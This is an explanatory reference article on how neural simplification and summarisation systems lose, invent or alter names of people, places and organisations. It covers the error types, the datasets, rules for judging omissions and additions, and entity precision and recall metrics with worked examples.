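# Lost and invented names in neural text simplification and rewriting

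## What rewriting systems do, and how names go wrong in them

Text simplification means rewriting a text to make it easier to read while keeping its main idea and most of its meaning. Automatic systems sometimes drop the names of people, places and organisations, or add names that were not in the original. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The original sentence reports that Mary Barra became chief executive of General Motors in 2014, making her the first woman to run a major car company. A simplification system turned it into "Also, just one woman leads a major automobile company." The output is short, grammatical and easy to read, but it names neither Barra nor General Motors. Devaraj and colleagues gave it their most serious grade of deletion, which they reserve for outputs that no longer preserve the main idea.

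### Simplification and its neighbours

Definitions of text simplification differ on how much information a system may remove. *A Survey on Text Simplification* (Sikka and Mago, 2020) distinguishes a narrow sense, in which the language gets simpler and all the information stays, from a broad one that also includes explaining material and omitting peripheral information. *Data-Driven Sentence Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia, 2020) takes the more permissive view that an editor may "remove details that could distract the reader" from the central message. A system that drops the name Barra therefore fails under the narrow definition, but under the broad one someone must first decide whether the name was a detail.

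The intended readers of simplified text include children, language learners, adults with low literacy, people with aphasia, dyslexia or autism, and laypeople reading technical material such as medical research. Alva-Manchego and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people with dyslexia read a text faster when its words were more common and understood it better when its words were shorter. By that standard many proper names are hard words, but a system can't replace a surname with a simpler word as it usually would, because a surname has no easier synonym.

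Readers seem to value what these systems produce. In the reader study of *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), participants preferred the machine's simplification to the original for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. They could see both versions, but ordinary readers usually have only the simplified one, where a wrong name looks the same as a right one.

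Summarisation aims to cut length and content, whereas a simplified text can be longer than its source because it explains a term or spells out who "she" is. To measure how close the two tasks come, Magnifico and Barbu (2025), in *Can summarization approximate simplification?*, ran a summariser over 1,913 news articles that professional editors had also simplified to four levels. They compared the summaries with the editors' versions using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. Summarising paragraph by paragraph scored 0.654 against the lightest simplification and 0.451 against the heaviest. Summarising whole articles never scored above 0.141. ROUGE-L compares wording rather than meaning, so the texts are probably more alike than these scores suggest. Even so, a finding about names in summaries may not hold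 for simplification.

*Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) sorts 25 paraphrasing tasks and treats simplification as paraphrase that must also make the text more readable. It classes simplification among the tasks that keep the meaning exactly, but its own example loses some of the meaning. "He settled in London, devoting himself chiefly to practical teaching" becomes "He lived in London. He was a teacher." The new version keeps the name London but omits that the teaching was practical.

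### How a model writes a sentence

Nearly all these systems produce text one token at a time. A token is a word or, in most current models, a fragment of one, so an unusual surname may take several. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program starts from some initial text, computes a probability for each token that could come next, chooses one, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. The simplest rule for choosing, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Other rules draw at random in proportion to the probabilities.

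An encoder-decoder model is a neural network with two parts. The encoder converts each source token into a list of numbers that represents the token in its context, and the decoder writes the output. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) uses a baseline summariser whose decoder begins each step with an attention distribution, a set of weights over the source words that add up to one. The decoder averages the encoder's lists using those weights. It then uses this average and a running record of the output so far to compute a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary.

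Suppose a decoder is rewriting the invented sentence "Clara Whitcombe joined Norvane Shipping in Rotterdam as chief engineer" and has so far written "Clara Whitcombe works for Norvane Shipping in". It might give "Rotterdam" a probability of 0.6 and "Antwerp" 0.15, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. Attention to "Rotterdam" in the source has raised that word's probability without reducing the others to zero. Random sampling will therefore produce "Antwerp" about one time in seven. Greedy decoding avoids the mistake here, but it would write "Antwerp" every time if the two probabilities were swapped. Every later word then depends on the one chosen.

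Training does not rule out wrong names. Developers give the network a source and a reference, which is a human rewriting of that source, and adjust the network to raise the probability of each reference word in turn. See and colleagues write the penalty at one step as −log P(w\*), where w\* is the reference word at that position, and average it over all the steps. Every position therefore carries the same weight, whether the word is "in" or "Rotterdam". Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this training does not necessarily reward a summariser for being faithful to its source. Names are also hard to learn because there are many of them and each occurs only a few times in the training data. *Query-Based Abstractive Summarization Using Neural Networks* (2017) gives this difficulty as a reason for letting a model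 copy.

Early models with a fixed vocabulary could not write a name from outside it at all. When See and colleagues ran their baseline on a story about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency, it put two unknown-word markers where his name belonged. Their remedy was a model that can also copy. At each step it computes a number g between 0 and 1 and mixes two probabilities for each word w:

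P(w) = g · V(w) + (1 − g) · A(w)

Here V(w) is the probability from the vocabulary and A(w) is the total attention on w in the source. With this addition, the network reproduced Buhari's name correctly. However, no rule requires it to copy a name. It learns from examples how to set g, which See and colleagues describe as a "soft switch".

See's model is a recurrent network, which processes text one token after another. Most later systems use the Transformer, a design that relates all the tokens of a text to one another through attention. BART and T5 are encoder-decoder Transformers pretrained on large amounts of text. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) explain in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* that BART learned by reconstructing deliberately corrupted passages. T5 learned from a mixture of language modelling and tasks such as translation and summarisation,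 all with text as both input and output. Researchers then fine-tune such a model by training it further on examples of their own task.

A large language model usually has no separate encoder. It receives the instruction and the source as one text and continues from there. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a simplifier of this sort. Its prompt tells GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as a writer of plain-language medical summaries, change as little as possible and preserve important numbers such as participant counts. The system generates five candidates at different temperatures, from 0 to 1.0, and keeps the one that scores best. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most probable token, and higher temperatures let it choose less probable ones. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) used a temperature of 1.0 for every model it tested.

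An instruction to preserve names changes the probabilities of a model's possible next tokens, often by a lot, but it doesn't rule out any wrong name. In *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) examined simplifications from systems that all used large language models, and found both statements that contradicted the source and losses of important content.

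### Four errors

A named entity is a person, place, organisation or other thing with a proper name. The invented sentence about Clara Whitcombe can illustrate the four relevant errors.

| Error | What happens | Invented output |
|---|---|---|
| Entity hallucination | The output contains a named entity that the source does not support | Clara Whitcombe left Halden Lines for Norvane Shipping in Rotterdam. |
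| Entity disappearance (or omission) | The output neither mentions nor clearly refers to a named entity in the source | An engineer has a new job in Rotterdam. |
| Entity substitution | A different entity stands where the source entity belongs | Clara Whitcombe joined Norvane Shipping in Antwerp. |
| Entity distortion | The entity is recognisable, but its name is misspelled or partly wrong | Clara Whitcomb joined Norvale Shipping in Rotterdam. |

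A system that replaces Rotterdam with Antwerp has dropped one name and hallucinated another. A study that counts only missing and added names will record this substitution twice.

In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024) fine-tuned BART to write sentences from structured data. Given a set of facts about Nurhan Atasoy, who lives in Istanbul, the model changed her name to "Guran Ataturk", altered the title of her award and left out Turkey. The annotators marked Turkey as an omission and the other two errors as distortions. Since Ataturk is another person's name, that change could also be called a substitution. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, summarisers changed the name of the British politician Zac Goldsmith to "Nigel Goldsmith" in one case and "Zac Goldwin" in another. People make such mistakes too, and Maynez and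 colleagues themselves call Goldsmith "Zac Smith" when they describe the article.

Other classifications group errors differently. Devaraj and colleagues classify insertions, deletions and substitutions of any kind of information, and count an added proper noun among the smallest insertions. Maynez and colleagues divide hallucinations into extrinsic ones, which bring in material from outside the source, and intrinsic ones, which misuse material inside it. "Nigel" is extrinsic. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", from the same article, is intrinsic because both names come from the source but the claim has no support there. None of the four errors in the table covers that case, because the names themselves are unchanged.

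### Recognising names, and judging them against the source or the world

Named-entity recognition (NER) software finds the names in a text and labels each by type. In the Whitcombe sentence, it should mark a person, an organisation and a place. Most large studies find lost and invented names by running NER on the source and the output, then comparing the two lists of names.

What goes on the lists depends on the tool and its settings, so two studies that both report on "entities" may have counted rather different things. *Simpler becomes Harder* (2024), a study of how classifiers behave on simplified text, looks for ten types, including products, laws, languages and works of art. Nan and colleagues leave out dates, times and numerals, because the same date can appear in too many forms to match reliably. *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (2025) uses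 a recogniser for biomedical terms.

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, and factual if it agrees with the world. If a simplifier writes that Whitcombe works "in Rotterdam, in the Netherlands", and the source doesn't name the country, the addition is factual but, by a strict standard, unfaithful. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls such additions factual hallucinations and allows that they could improve a summary. Conversely, if the source has a name wrong and the output repeats it, the output is faithful but not factual.

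Papers use "factuality" and "faithfulness" differently. Devaraj and colleagues have "factuality" in their title but judge outputs against the source, so their results concern faithfulness. Vendeville and colleagues use "faithfulness hallucination" only for statements that contradict the source. The remark about the Netherlands does not contradict it, so they would call the remark a clarification if the intended reader needs it, and out-of-scope generation if not.

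### The data

Simplification systems are trained mostly on two collections, WikiLarge and Newsela. WikiLarge pairs nearly 300,000 sentences from English Wikipedia with sentences from Simple English Wikipedia, a version for learners and others who want plainer text. Software matched the sentences, sometimes incorrectly. Newsela consists of news articles that professional editors rewrote for several school grades, down to third grade. The editors worked on whole articles, so a name missing from one simplified sentence may have moved to the next.

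*ASSET* (Alva-Manchego, Martin and colleagues, 2020) is used mainly for tuning and testing. It has ten simplifications for each of 2,359 Wikipedia sentences, written by crowd workers who could delete what seemed unnecessary. The sentences came from an older collection, TurkCorpus, whose human references also contain some mistakes with names. One TurkCorpus worker mistook the book title *Saturday* for the day of the week and wrote "His next work at Saturday will be a successful Neurosurgeon."

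In medicine, researchers pair technical abstracts from the Cochrane Library, a database of systematic reviews of clinical trials, with the library's plain-language summaries. MedEasi pairs short medical texts with simpler versions. The important entities in both are mostly treatments and conditions, and much less often people.

The evidence from summarisation comes largely from two sets of news articles. XSum has 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary that is often the article's own opening line. When it is, the source text is the rest of the article, which may not repeat a name from that line. CNN/DailyMail pairs some 300,000 articles with summaries of three or four sentences. One version replaces all the names with numbered identifiers, so results on that version are little help in judging whether a model can spell them.

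Most findings on generating text from structured data come from WebNLG, which contains about 47,000 pairs. Each pair matches a small set of facts from DBpedia, a database of subject–property–object statements, with a text that crowd workers wrote to express them. Because the input lists its entities, an annotator can check each one against the output without having to find the names in a source text first.

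## Deciding which missing or added names are errors

Human editors drop and add names on purpose, so anyone counting lost and invented names must first decide which changes are mistakes. Sun, Jin and Wan (2021), in *Document-Level Text Simplification*, compare two texts about Landudal, a commune in Brittany. The longer text mentions that the writer Angèle Jacq was born there, while the simpler one gives only the commune's location. Sun and colleagues accept such cuts as long as nothing important is lost, and a reader who wants to know what Landudal is doesn't need Jacq's name. However, *JEBS* (2025), which presents a dataset of simplified biomedical terms, warns that removing too much can confuse readers.

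Guidelines for easy language take a similar view. The definition in *Easy Finnish*, from Selkokeskus, Finland's centre for easy language, includes limiting the amount of information. Inclusion Europe's *Information for all* (2017), a set of standards for readers with intellectual disabilities, tells writers to give people all the information they need, but only the important points. Its standards for written text have no separate rule for choosing which people or places to keep.

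### Hard cases

A pronoun or a description can replace a name without losing the entity. If an output reads "Clara Whitcombe joined Norvane Shipping. She is an engineer," the reader knows who "she" is. The replacement fails when the reader can't tell who or what it refers to. In an example from Vendeville and colleagues, the source reports that aspirin reduced the risk of heart attack in patients over 50, and the whole simplification is "It reduces the risk of heart attack." Inclusion Europe advises writers to use the proper name wherever a pronoun is unclear, and the EU Publications Office tells them in *Easy to read* to "specify the person". *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that applies this advice, using a prompt that tells a model to check every pronoun in a simplified document and clarify the unclear ones.

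Restoring a name in this way can look like inventing one. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the source describes Winston Churchill as a great politician and statesman, then says in the next sentence, "He also won the Nobel Prize for literature in 1953." The simplified text is "Winston Churchill won the Nobel Prize in 1953." A checker that compares sentences one by one will pair this with the second source sentence, find no person's name there, and report Churchill as a hallucination. It will also report his name as missing from the first sentence, which has no counterpart in the output. Comparing the whole documents avoids both errors. From a sample of 100 pairs of Wikipedia articles, Sun and colleagues estimate that 92% contain a change of this type. Any name that moves from one sentence to another causes the same false alarms.

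A system that received only the sentence beginning "He also won" and wrote "Winston Churchill" would have guessed the name. The finished text would still be faithful to the document, but a developer looking for faults in the system would want to know about the guess.

A checker that looks for exact matches can wrongly flag shortened names as errors. In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023) examined 290 names and quantities from news summaries written by BART, half of them chosen because they had no exact match in the source. About 86 of those 145 did appear in the source in another form, such as a different spelling or date format. A short form is acceptable if it still picks out the same entity. "Whitcombe" is enough for Clara Whitcombe unless the text also mentions her brother. The Churchill example shortens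 "Nobel Prize for literature" to "Nobel Prize", which is still true but doesn't tell the reader which prize he won.

Easy-language guidelines are stricter about short forms because these can make a text harder to read. Inclusion Europe asks writers to use the same word for the same thing throughout a document, and to write "the European Union" rather than "EU". A text that alternates between "Clara Whitcombe", "Ms Whitcombe" and "the engineer" may therefore be faithful but still hard for its readers. This is a readability fault and shouldn't be counted as a lost name.

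Replacing a place with its country is often safe. The test is whether the source, together with the fact that the place is in that country, guarantees the new statement. If Whitcombe works in Rotterdam, she works in the Netherlands. But if Norvane is the largest employer in Rotterdam, it may not be the largest in the Netherlands, and if it has no office in Rotterdam, it may still have one in Amsterdam. Replacing a broad term with a narrower one usually fails the test. *Elaborative Simplification* (Srikanth and Li, 2020) reproduces a news passage about pollution "flowing in from Asia", which a professional editor simplified to "pollution from China". Unless the article names China elsewhere, the editor has made a new claim.

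Added explanations are the hardest case, because good editors write so many of them. Srikanth and Li searched the simplest versions of 1,042 Newsela articles for sentences whose content was missing from the original. Annotators confirmed 1,299, and the true number is higher because they did not check every candidate. In *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion*, Wu, Sheffield and colleagues (2023) asked annotators what each of these sentences explained. In 31.4% of cases, the explained words included a proper noun. For example, when two brothers reach the Rio Grande, the editor adds that the river divides the United States from Mexico. The explanation itself can also introduce a new name. Where another article reports that the government is split into two parties, the editor adds, "One party is the Democrats."

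Wu and colleagues treat each explanation as the answer to a question the text raises, such as "What is an example of one of these parties?" This helps separate explanations from other additions. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a simplified text about a Berlin radio station adds a German radio award for its morning show. They say that added sentences are often explanatory, but nothing in the original text raises a question about awards.

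### Importance depends on the reader

Vendeville and colleagues turn these judgments into definitions by dividing a text into facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Clara Whitcombe, joined, Norvane Shipping). S is the set of facts in the source, G is the set in the generated output, and I is the set of facts important for the purpose of the simplification. These sets define four categories.

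| Category | Facts it contains | Error? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of informative content | In S and I, but not in G | Yes |
| Summarisation | In S, but in neither I nor G | No |
| Clarification | In G and I, but not in S | No |
| Out-of-scope generation | In G, but in neither S nor I | Yes |

Vendeville and colleagues assume that every important fact is true and on topic, so a false addition can never be a clarification. They also assume that the source is true.

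Whether a missing or added name is an error depends mostly on the set I, as an invented example shows. The source is "Clara Whitcombe, a former student of Pieter Hoeksma, joined Norvane Shipping in Rotterdam as chief engineer." The output is "Clara Whitcombe is the new chief engineer of a shipping company in Rotterdam, a city in the Netherlands." One group of readers is learning English in Brazil and uses the text for practice. The other group is jobseekers in Rotterdam who read with difficulty and want to know which companies are hiring.

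| Change | Learners in Brazil | Jobseekers in Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|
| "Norvane Shipping" missing | Summarisation | Loss of informative content |
| "Pieter Hoeksma" missing | Summarisation | Summarisation |
| "the Netherlands" added | Clarification | Out-of-scope generation |

Two of the three verdicts change even though the output is the same. The definitions do not specify who decides what belongs in I, and Vendeville and colleagues leave the needs of each audience to later work. Their annotators often disagreed about simplification errors. *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* tests two ways of deciding which missing entities matter. One version of its system treats them all as important and restores every one, while another has GPT-4 rank them and restores only the top three.

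Vendeville and colleagues describe out-of-scope generation as facts that are "new and not important", and the table above follows that wording. Their printed formula is G ∖ I, meaning everything in G that is not in I, which also includes unimportant facts that the system copied from the source. Under this formula, a simplification that kept Angèle Jacq in the text about Landudal would contain an out-of-scope error, even though Jacq is in the original. To match the wording, the formula should be G ∖ I ∖ S, which also removes the source facts.

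Their definitions of overgeneralisation and overspecification have a bigger problem. Overgeneralisation means replacing a concept with a more general one so that the new fact contradicts the source. The definition of overspecification also uses "more general", which must be a slip, because the example replaces "wildlife" with "polar bears". Both formulas have an implication arrow from the source fact to the new fact. If the arrow means "implies", the new fact follows from the source and so doesn't contradict it. If it should mean "does not imply", the new fact only lacks support, which is weaker than a contradiction. In one of the examples, "Insects like bees and butterflies are vital for pollination" becomes "Insects are vital for pollination", which doesn't contradict the source either.

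The test for places and countries can replace both definitions. A broader or narrower term is an error of faithfulness if the new statement does not follow from the source. If it does follow, annotators only have to decide whether the reader needed the detail. They should also count each such edit only once, even if it fits two categories. Vendeville and colleagues list the aspirin sentence under both overgeneralisation and loss of informative content, and replacing "Norvane Shipping" with "a shipping company" could also fit both.

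### How often unsupported names are true

Whether to tolerate added names depends partly on how many of them are true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled 2,838 entities, including dates and numbers, in 800 summaries that BART wrote of XSum news articles. If the article did not support an entity, the annotators looked it up on Wikipedia or Google. They found 441 unsupported entities that were true and 421 that were false or impossible to verify, so about half (51%) were true. These figures exclude another 55 entities that misused something in the article. For example, one summary placed a power station in Swansea, the home city of a man who died at the station. Counting these 55 lowers the true share to 48%.

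Some of the true additions are helpful. BART wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" where an article had only "Mr Juncker". It also correctly added Cardiff to a story about a chameleon that a dog walker found in Marl Park. But in a summary about the siege of a Sydney café, it gave the café the wrong name, Waverley.

Cao and colleagues also built a test to separate true additions from false ones. For an entity e, they compute two probabilities:

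prior(e) = P(e | c)

posterior(e) = P(e | c, S)

Here c is the rest of the summary, with a blank where the entity was, and S is now the full source text. BART computes the prior by filling the blank without the source. A second version of BART, trained to fill such blanks using the source, computes the posterior. Many cities could fill the blank in "a chameleon that was found in a ___ park", so the prior for Cardiff should be low. The article mentions Marl Park and RSPCA Cymru, a Welsh animal charity, which should raise the posterior. If a name is wrong, the source should raise its probability little or not at all.

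The classifier uses the prior and posterior probabilities and whether the entity appears in the source. It finds the 20 labelled entities with the most similar values and takes the majority label. On held-out entities, it separated true from false with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for a rule that treats every name absent from the source as false. On a 100-point score that balances false alarms against misses, the classifier fell from 81.8 to 80.1 without the prior and to 70.3 without the posterior, so comparing the two probabilities adds little to using the posterior alone. The classifier is too weak to approve names by itself, because it identified only 56% of the false entities when it had to sort entities into supported, true but unsupported, and false.

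Cao and colleagues then retrained BART with a penalty for names that the classifier labeled false, but none for true additions. The share of entities absent from the source fell from 42.0% to 37.2%, while the share labeled as true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. The rise in true additions is weak evidence because the same classifier was used to set the penalty and evaluate the result, but two separate automatic measures of faithfulness also improved slightly.

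Other studies found that a much smaller share of hallucinations were correct. Maynez and colleagues also used XSum and outside sources, but found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. They tested older models and judged each summary as a whole. The summary with "Zac Goldwin" correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016, but they counted all of it as false because the name was wrong. Cao and colleagues would have counted the date as correct.

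Akani and colleagues found that annotators could infer only 29% of the entities that were absent from the source in any form. This figure measures something different from the 51% of Cao and colleagues. Akani and colleagues asked whether the article supports the entity. They accepted "USA" where the article has "New York", but counted a name as a hallucination if confirming it took outside knowledge, even when it was true. Cao and colleagues treated anything inferable as supported and left it out of their 51%. Under Cao and colleagues' rule, Cardiff is a true addition, but Akani and colleagues would probably call it a hallucination.

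The data differ too. Akani and colleagues took their annotated sample from CNN/DailyMail, whose reference summaries stay closer to the articles than XSum's do. They found that, with ordinary decoding, 0.5% of the entities in BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries were absent from the source, against 27.7% on XSum. Many XSum references include background that the article lacks, so a model trained on them gets more practice at adding names, including true ones. The 29% is also imprecise because it represents about 17 of 59 entities.

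### Strict and permissive rules

Under a strict rule, every unsupported name is an error. The best argument for this rule is that people read a simplified text because they can't easily read the original, so they will struggle to notice a wrong addition and will assume the original author supplied it. In the data of Cao and colleagues, allowing all additions would have let through almost as many false names as true ones. Newer models may do better, but even correct knowledge goes out of date. Cao and colleagues traced many of BART's true additions to the XSum training articles. Juncker left office in 2019, and a model that learned his title from older articles could keep using it.

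A permissive rule accepts additions that are true and useful. Maynez and colleagues take this position for summaries, while noting that researchers have reached no consensus. The case is stronger for simplification, where explaining is part of the job. Inclusion Europe tells writers to explain in the text, rather than in a footnote, that Peter Smith is president of a self-advocacy organisation. In *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) had annotators label 2,740 sentences from 200 human-written summaries of medical research. The annotators classed 44% of the sentences as added explanation and could not verify 66% of those, or about 29% of all the sentences, from the scientific abstract. A strict checker would therefore flag much competent human writing, although the study counts sentences rather than names, and the summary writers knew their full studies as well as the abstracts.

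The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can check the additions. The automatic measure by You and Guo compares simplified sentences with the abstract alone, but it also checks explanations against medical textbooks and a clinical reference work. An editor can look up a public figure or a city in the same way. For a private person in a letter or a court file, there may be nothing to consult, and then only the strict rule is safe.

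### A decision rule

Before checking, write down who will read the text and what they need from it. Compare the output with the whole source document.

1. If a source name is missing, look for a pronoun, description or short form that clearly refers to the same entity. If there is one, there is no error.
2. If there is none, ask whether these readers need the entity. If they do, count a disappearance. Otherwise, accept the cut.
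3. If a broader or narrower term has replaced a name, count an error of faithfulness unless the source guarantees the new statement. If it does, apply step 2 to the lost detail.
4. If the output contains a name that the source does not support in any form, count a hallucination. Make an exception only if the name answers a question these readers would have and someone has confirmed it in a reliable outside source. Record these exceptions separately, so that a strict count remains possible.

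## Counting names: entity precision and recall

Only someone who knows the readers can apply that whole rule, but software can do much of the comparison. A developer chooses which types of entity to count, runs NER on the source and the output, normalises the names, matches them, counts the results and inspects a sample by hand. Choices in these steps can change a score by more than the difference between two systems.

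### Choosing, finding and normalising the names

Nan and colleagues count seven types of entity in summaries: people, organisations, countries and cities, other locations, facilities such as airports, named events, and national, religious or political groups. The short list keeps matching simple, but it omits dates, so changing the year of Mary Barra's appointment from 2014 to 2004 does not count as an error. In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) also count dates and numbers and, in medical texts, medical conditions.

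A compromise is to score numbers and dates separately, with their own matching rules. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, do this for summaries. They accept a number if it equals one in the source, lies within 5% of one, or can be calculated from several, and they convert expressions such as "last Tuesday" into calendar dates. The 5% rule lets a writer round 2,487,000 to 2.5 million. Read literally, it also allows 1990 in place of 2014, which differs by about 1%, so years need a stricter rule.

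Specialised text may need a specialised recogniser. *Automatic Simplification of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Descriptions* (2026), a study of texts about software security flaws, uses one built for that field. It compares the average number of names before and after simplification, and all but one of its systems reduced that number. But replacing Rotterdam with Antwerp leaves the count unchanged, so detecting substitutions requires matching the names themselves.

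*Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification* (Lamelas, 2026) compares the names that NER finds in a simplified sentence with those it finds in the source. If NER finds "Norvane Shipping" in the output but misses it in the source, the comparison wrongly counts the name as a hallucination. Nan and colleagues avoid this problem by searching the source text itself for each output name. Measuring lost names still requires an NER list from the source, so any name that NER misses there is left out of the count. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. The recogniser that Akani and colleagues chose scores about 91 out of 100 on a standard test that penalises both missed and wrongly marked names.

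Normalising removes differences that don't matter, such as capitals, possessive endings and titles like "Ms". Katwe and colleagues also expand abbreviations, so that "WHO" becomes "World Health Organization". This is safe only when the abbreviation has one likely meaning in the text. "GM", for example, could mean "General Motors" or "genetically modified".

The developer must also decide whether to count every mention or each distinct name once. Suppose an output mentions Mary Barra four times, General Motors once and Ford, which is invented, once. Five of the six mentions are supported, but only two of the three distinct names are. Distinct names are the better unit for simplification, because easy-language writers repeat names on purpose, and counting every repetition would reduce the effect of an invented name on the score.

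### Matching rules

*IRC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify entities from hints in people's reminiscences, tries four matching rules from strict to loose:

1. The names are identical, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces.
2. One name is a listed alias of the other in Wikidata, a public database.
3. One name contains the other.
4. The names share at least half of their words, counting each distinct word in the pair once.

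Its main score for open-ended answers accepts only the first two.

Nan and colleagues use a looser rule, meant to accept "Barack Obama" where the source has only "Obama". An output name passes if any word or run of words in it appears anywhere in the source, ignoring capitalization and excluding common words such as "the". But "George Washington" also passes if the source names George Bush, and "General Electric" passes if the source mentions the general public. "Nigel Goldsmith", the invented name from the article about Zac Goldsmith, passes too. The rule will therefore tend to overstate precision, and it will miss substitutions in which the two names share a word.

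*Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2021) allows small differences in spelling by using edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one name into another. Two names match if this number, adjusted for length, is at most 0.4. The table applies five rules to made-up example pairs, dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer name.

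| Source name | Output name | Same entity? | Identical | One contains the other | Any shared word | Half the words shared | Edit distance ≤ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | GM | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mary Barra | Barra | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| George Bush | George Washington | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Bank of England | Bank of America | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
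| Austria | Australia | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

None of these rules recognises GM, which needs an alias list. Such lists cover companies and public figures well, but they won't contain Clara Whitcombe. An edit-distance rule that accepts misspellings also misses distortions. Faille and colleagues reused their detector in the 2024 study that produced the text about Nurhan Atasoy. The detector flagged her changed name and the omission of Turkey, but not the altered title of her award, most of which was still correct.

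A reasonable default is to accept an output name if it is a known alias, or if all its words occur together in one source name of the same type. This rule handles all five pairs correctly. It also rejects "George Washington" when the source mentions George Bush and, separately, the city of Washington. It flags "Mary Barra" if the source has only "Barra", which is useful because someone should check the first name the system added. Under any rule, storing the reason for each match lets a developer see how much the score depends on loose matches.

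### The formulas

Let *a* be the number of names in the output and *m* the number of those that match the source. Let *b* be the number of names in the source and *k* the number of those that match the output.

entity precision = m / a

entity recall = k / b

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

hallucination rate = 100 × (outputs with at least one unmatched name) / (all outputs)

Nan and colleagues introduced this form of precision for summaries and called it "precision-source". Akani and colleagues instead report the percentage of output names without a match, which they call hallucination risk. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The numbers *m* and *k* are equal when each output name matches exactly one source name and no two match the same source name. They can differ if, for example, the software treats "Mary Barra" and "Barra"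 in the output as two names.

In the General Motors sentence from the start of this reference, for example, the source names are Mary Barra and General Motors, not counting the date.

| Output | Output names | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Barra became head of General Motors. | 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 | 1 | No |
| Also, just one woman leads a major automobile company. | 0 | 0/0, undefined | 0/2 = 0 | 0 by convention | No |
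| Mary Barra became head of Ford in Detroit. | 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.4 | Yes |

The hallucination rate for the three outputs is 33%. The output with no names counts as free of hallucinations even though it has lost every name, so a developer who looked only at this rate could lower it by deleting names. In the last output, Ford lowers both precision and recall because it replaces General Motors, while Detroit lowers only precision because it is added without replacing a name.

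A micro average pools all the names before dividing. The three outputs contain five names, of which three match, so micro precision is 3/5, or 0.60. A macro average computes a score for each output and then averages the scores, but one of the scores here is undefined. Leaving it out gives (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.67. Treating it as 1, because the output invented nothing, gives 0.78, and treating it as 0 gives 0.44. A paper that reports macro precision should therefore state how it treats undefined scores.

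Micro averages give more weight to texts with many names, while macro averages weight every text equally. In Nan and colleagues' results for BART, the two differ by at most 0.3 percentage points for precision against the source, but by up to 3 points for precision against the reference. For simplification, reporting precision and recall separately is also useful, because low recall may reflect legitimate cuts, whereas low precision usually needs an explanation.

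None of these scores depends on what the text says about the names. If the source is "Anna Lee sued Paul Ortiz" and the output is "Paul Ortiz sued Anna Lee", precision, recall and F1 are all 1. In the data of Faille and colleagues, the input to one system placed a monument in Adams County, Pennsylvania, with Cumberland County to its north, and the system's output put the monument in Cumberland County. Recall falls because Adams County is missing, but precision is still 1. In the hand-checked sample of Akani and colleagues, 10% of the names that appeared in the source were used wrongly in the summary.

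### Recall against the source or a reference

Nan and colleagues also define recall, which they compute against the reference summary rather than the source. A good summary leaves out most of the names in a long article, so low recall against the source would be little evidence of a bad summary. A simplification usually keeps more of its source, so recall against the source is a useful measure of what share of the names survived. Recall against a reference measures only the share of names in one editor's version that also appear in the system's output.

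Recall against the source and recall against the reference can differ sharply. Suppose an editor simplifies the Barra sentence to "Mary Barra runs a big car company in Detroit." The output "Mary Barra became head of General Motors" has a recall of 1 against the source but 1/2 against the reference, because it lacks Detroit. Adding Detroit would raise the second score, even though the source doesn't mention it. For this reason, Nan and colleagues deleted every sentence with an unsupported name from the test references before they compared systems. They dropped an example only if its reference had no sentences left.

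A reference is still useful for judging which omissions matter, because an editor's choice is evidence about what readers need. Several references are better, since each reflects only one editor's choice. If three of four editors kept General Motors, losing it is more worrying than losing a name that all four cut.

Katwe and colleagues use a single entity index to compare the names in the source, reference and output. The index takes five measures of overlap among the three lists, applies an exponential function to each, and divides the sum of the two desirable ones by the sum of all five. One of the desirable measures rewards any name shared by the output and the reference, even if the source lacks it. Across 16 summarisation systems, the index correlated with human ratings at 0.58, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE.

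The index is hard to interpret as a score for a single text. By the printed formula, an output whose names exactly match those in both the source and the reference scores only 0.50, while an output with the same number of names, all invented, scores 0.30. The matching output scores low partly because the formula for "over focus", meant for source names that the reference omits, also counts names that all three texts share. Plain precision and recall are easier to interpret.

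### Pronouns, other languages and unlisted names

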